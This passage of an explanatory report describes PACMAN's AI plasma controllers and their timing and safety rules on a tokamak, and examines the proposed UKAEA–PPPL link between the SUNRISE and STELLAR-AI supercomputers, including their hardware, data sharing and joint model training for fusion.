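| Follow a pressure target and create a layer that holds heat in the core | Particle beams and microwave heating | 0.8 ms |
| Avoid tearing modes | Aim of the microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms |
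| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | Nothing directly | 0.2 ms |
| Reduce waves driven by fast particles | Particle beams | 0.65 ms |
| Match target profiles of density and rotation | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms |

AI had the most control in the first experiment. The researchers trained the controller by trial and error in a simulator, and in the tokamak it set the heating power itself, within fixed safety limits. The edge-burst predictor only calculated the risk of a burst, typically about 100 milliseconds ahead, and passed it to a separate program that determined the response.

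Prediction matters as much as speed in controlling tearing modes, in which field lines break and reconnect. Conventional controllers react after a tearing mode has started, whereas PACMAN's model estimated the probability that one would form. Above 10 percent, the controller aimed one microwave source at the layer where the mode would appear. Above 20 percent, it redirected a second, and so on. Hiro Farre Kaga, who led the work with Rothstein, told Hale that the model predicts the mode about 200 milliseconds in advance. Redirecting the microwaves takes roughly 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, which leaves some time to spare, so running the 0.6-millisecond model ten times faster would make almost no difference.

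Rothstein told Hale that the whole framework typically takes about 20 milliseconds per cycle. That allows 250 rounds of measurement and adjustment in a five-second pulse. Rothstein and colleagues say PACMAN would be too slow to respond when the plasma suddenly moves up or down, which can end a pulse in less than a millisecond, so a tokamak would need a faster conventional controller for that.

PACMAN's safety rules are deliberately simple. If a controller lacks a necessary measurement, it sends no command. If two controllers make conflicting requests, PACMAN carries out neither and alerts the operators. Hale says the last stage "resolves conflicts", which overstates its ability. The researchers acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest adding an automatic shutdown sequence. A power plant would need a better way to handle conflicts, since it would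 have many controllers sharing the same heating systems.

The paper is also stronger on engineering than on results. It shows that different kinds of AI can run on time in a real tokamak, and the group has used PACMAN in four experiments besides these five. But the paper reports running times rather than success rates, and leaves detailed results to separate papers. These figures alone don't show how many tearing modes PACMAN prevented that an ordinary controller would have missed.

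PACMAN runs on ordinary CPUs, and one of the main tools for installing networks limits each file to about 3 megabytes. A cluster such as STELLAR-AI could therefore train the networks while a modest computer runs them. One of the five controllers already suits this arrangement because operators can load new values into its wave-detecting network during an experiment, without rebuilding the control software, or retrain it between sessions.

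The first model took months to install, mostly because the team was building the framework at the same time, but the second took a couple of days. Moving PACMAN to NSTX-U would mean connecting it to different sensors and heating systems and retraining its models on a differently shaped plasma. But its basic structure should be familiar there. PACMAN has separate layers for hardware commands, data processing and high-level goals, a design that engineers first introduced in the control system of the original NSTX.

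## The planned link with Britain's SUNRISE supercomputer

Until NSTX-U restarts, any new measurements of spherical-tokamak plasmas for STELLAR-AI will have to come from another machine, most likely MAST Upgrade, UKAEA's tokamak in Oxfordshire. On September 14, 2026, UKAEA and PPPL signed a Joint Declaration of Intent in London about connecting STELLAR-AI to SUNRISE, UKAEA's new AI supercomputer. They call the proposed partnership the SUNRISE–STELLAR-AI Federation. In computing, a federation is a group of separately managed systems that users can work across.

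### An agreement to explore

UKAEA announced the declaration under a headline about supercomputers "to be linked across Atlantic", but the text describes an agreement "to explore linking" them and mostly discusses what the federation "would" do. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero was bolder. In *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026), a release published before the signing, it promised that the agreement would "launch a new supercomputing partnership". PPPL was more careful, with a headline, reproduced by Targeted News Service, about experts who "make a plan to connect research" and a line beneath it that called the federation "proposed".

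The cautious wording fits the document better, because a declaration of intent normally records what the parties hope to do without committing them to it. UKAEA reports that the two laboratories have discussed possible next steps, such as exploring digital twins of both tokamaks, but it gives no date for connecting the computers.

The declaration builds on a broader memorandum of understanding that UKAEA and PPPL signed on June 25. The memorandum covers staff exchanges, access to each other's research facilities, joint projects, instruments for ITER and advanced computing, according to Nuclear Engineering International. S&P Global reports that it would also allow the laboratories to share key technical data. This gives the federation a framework, but the permission to share data is general, so someone must still decide which data to share, with whom and on what terms.

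### What SUNRISE is

SUNRISE cost £45 million of public money, part of the £125 million the British government is investing in an "AI Growth Zone" at UKAEA's Culham Campus. UKAEA owns the computer and the University of Cambridge operates it. Far more is public about its hardware than about STELLAR-AI's. UKAEA's *SUNRISE* page lists 672 AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs, installed eight to a server, and a separate cluster of 192 Intel machines with two 56-core processors each. The cluster's CPU cores, about 21,500 in total, are for codes that don't run well on GPUs. The whole system draws 1.4 megawatts.

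UKAEA advertises "up to 6.76 Exaflops of AI-accelerated modelling" for SUNRISE, or 6.76 quintillion operations a second. This figure is for arithmetic at 8-bit precision, according to Computer Weekly's *Nuclear Fusion HPC*. TOP500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations at 64-bit precision, which most plasma codes need. In its June 2026 list, SUNRISE ranked 67th in the world at 34.77 petaflops, nearly 200 times less than the advertised figure. The lower figure is a better guide to how fast SUNRISE would run a conventional plasma code. SUNRISE is still large by the standards of fusion laboratories, with a theoretical peak of 46 petaflops, about 33 times the speed of Princeton's Traverse.

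It is less clear whether researchers can use SUNRISE yet. In March, the UK government's *£45M for UK's first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* gave June as the target for starting operation, while Culham Campus' *60 years of fusion at Culham* gives October. The TOP500 result shows that enough of the computer was working by June to complete a demanding benchmark, but engineers can run one long before outside users have accounts, software and storage. No public confirmation that researchers are using SUNRISE had been found by early December 2026.

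SUNRISE's location is uncertain. TOP500 lists it in Culham, while AMD, which made the GPUs, places the systems ranked 67th and 68th at the University of Cambridge. The computer may be in Cambridge, about 120 kilometres from the tokamak, and serve Culham remotely. The distance would make no practical difference for training neural networks. It would matter more if UKAEA wanted to use SUNRISE to control a plasma within milliseconds, which neither laboratory has proposed.

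### Why train on two tokamaks

UKAEA's main technical argument is that a model built on data from one machine can be inaccurate when applied to others. It gives no figures for the loss of accuracy. A tokamak's size, wall material and sensor positions hardly change from pulse to pulse, so a network trained only on that tokamak can't learn their effects. The network may also treat a quirk of the machine as physics. If one sensor always reads 2 percent too high, the network's predictions will be adjusted to that error and will be off on a machine whose sensor reads correctly.

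With data from two machines, the network is more likely to distinguish plasma behaviour from quirks of the equipment. MAST Upgrade and NSTX-U are convenient to compare because both are compact spherical tokamaks of similar design. A relationship that holds in one should often hold in the other, and when it doesn't, physicists have fewer differences between the machines to check.

The same similarity limits what a network can learn from the two tokamaks. A power plant would be much larger and hotter than either, and machines of about the same size provide little evidence about the effect of size. The formulas for ITER's exhaust heat had the same weakness, since several fitted the available data about equally well but gave different predictions for ITER. Joint training is therefore a good way to make a model work on both existing machines, but it gives much less assurance that the model will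 work on a new one.

Researchers could measure the benefit before NSTX-U restarts. They could train one network on MAST Upgrade data alone and another on MAST Upgrade data plus some of NSTX-U's 2016 pulses, then test both on NSTX-U pulses that neither had seen. A third network, trained only on NSTX-U data, would show whether the British data had helped. UKAEA's announcement includes no such result, so the federation's benefit is plausible but no published measurement supports it.

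The partners' long-term goal is a shared foundation model for spherical tokamaks and eventually for a wider range of tokamaks, according to World Nuclear News' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026). Two other projects have similar aims. IBM Research has released TokaMind, which it calls the first AI foundation model for a tokamak. It covers only one machine so far, but UKAEA scientists plan to contribute data from others. In July, Princeton University (2026) described a Genesis Mission project, involving PPPL scientists and the companies General Atomics and Next Step Fusion, to build a model that predicts plasma behaviour in several devices. Neither is described as part of the federation, but either could provide the first good evidence on how well joint training works.

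### Filling the gaps in the data

Rob Akers, UKAEA's director of computing programmes, wants to use simulation "to fill the gaps" in the experimental data and to extend them into conditions that neither tokamak has reached. Simulations of the second kind are harder to check. If MAST Upgrade has run at two heating powers but never at one in between, researchers can compare a simulation of the middle case with measurements on both sides. For a plasma far hotter than any in the data, they have only measurements from cooler plasmas, so a network trained on the simulation could learn the code's errors without anyone noticing.

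New experiments can measure some of the unexplored conditions. In November, World Nuclear News' *Heat raised for UK's MAST Upgrade fusion machine* (2026) reported that UKAEA had moved into position a 12-tonne box for two more neutral beam injectors, which heat the plasma by firing fast neutral atoms into it. The new injectors will double MAST Upgrade's heating power, and UKAEA expects the plasma temperature to rise from more than 30 million degrees Celsius to 60 million. Those conditions will be outside the training data of networks trained on older, cooler pulses, and the first hot pulses will be a useful test of both the networks and the simulations.

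NSTX-U can't yet contribute in the same way. Until its restart, expected in 2027, the American side would bring old measurements, codes and expertise.

### What the laboratories would have to share

The two laboratories would first need to put their experimental data into a common format. UKAEA still has some of this work to do, since Computer Weekly lists making its own data consistent, accessible and electronically readable among SUNRISE's tasks. General Atomics' group built an open platform for data from DIII-D and the older MAST, which suggests that British and American records can be combined. Decisions about access may be harder, since no published rule establishes whether STELLAR-AI's private partners could train their own models on MAST Upgrade's measurements.

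Trained models are much easier to move than raw data. Shantenu Jha of PPPL wants "models and experiments" to "move freely between the two systems". A network with a billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes and would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under two seconds. PPPL could train a network on its own measurements, then send it to Britain for further training without copying the raw data. But a network that trains on one dataset after another tends to forget part of the first. The laboratories would therefore have to mix in older examples or repeatedly combine separately trained copies.

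UKAEA says both computers will train the same AI models. The laboratories haven't published a method, but the computers are unlikely to train as a single machine. The GPUs in a cluster usually compare results after every training step, sometimes several times a second. Princeton and Oxfordshire are about 5,500 kilometres apart, so a signal through optical fibre takes at least 55 milliseconds for the round trip, and the connection carries far less data than a cluster's internal network. It would be more practical for each computer to work alone and exchange results occasionally, or for the two to test different versions of a model.

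PPPL also hopes researchers will be able to run each model on whichever computer suits it best. SUNRISE has AMD GPUs, while STELLAR-AI's new GPUs will probably come from NVIDIA. Common machine-learning software runs on both, so an ordinary neural network should need few changes. Programmers might have to adapt a plasma code again, however, as CGYRO's programmers did.

The exchange of computing time could be lopsided. World Nuclear News describes STELLAR-AI as a $13 million platform and converts SUNRISE's £45 million to $60.6 million, nearly five times as much. The $13 million isn't broken down, so it's unclear who is paying or how much is for hardware. If all of it went on equipment at SUNRISE's price per GPU, it would buy a system with roughly 140 GPUs. World Nuclear News also writes that STELLAR-AI is "to be operated" with Princeton's support, while UKAEA writes "operated". The difference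 is another small sign that the platform wasn't complete in September.

On these figures, American researchers would gain more from time on SUNRISE than British researchers would from time on STELLAR-AI, unless PPPL mainly contributes its codes and staff. UKAEA invites enquiries about future use of SUNRISE, but no public terms set out how many hours each side would offer, whose jobs would run first or who would pay. The federation is also supposed to offer training, workshops and research opportunities, which the laboratories could start without connecting their computers.

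### STEP and STAR

UKAEA names two designs that could benefit. STEP, the Spherical Tokamak for Energy Production, is Britain's programme to build a prototype fusion power plant and demonstrate fusion energy in the 2040s. STAR, the Spherical Tokamak Advanced Reactor, is a PPPL concept for a compact plant. UKAEA doesn't specify which design problems the joint models would address for either design.

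The British government already plans to use SUNRISE for STEP and for LIBRTI, a programme to develop ways of breeding tritium fuel, so STEP doesn't depend on the federation for computing. The link would add NSTX-U's measurements and PPPL's models. These could help answer questions about the plasma, such as how well a spherical tokamak holds its heat, but they would help little with the tritium system, because neither experiment breeds its own fuel.

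The link's value to STEP also depends on when it arrives. In November, UK Fusion Energy, the government agency behind STEP, invited bids for £138 million of work, according to nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026), a repost of a Construction Index story. The five contracts cover the breeding blanket, the fuel cycle, test operations, the control system, and the integration of the whole plant. A reliable plasma model would be most useful for the last two, since the control system has to respond to the plasma and the other systems have to withstand it. Changes will become more expensive as these contractors settle the design, so a joint model that arrives late may be more useful for operating STEP than for designing it.

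No further step towards the federation itself had come to light by early December 2026.
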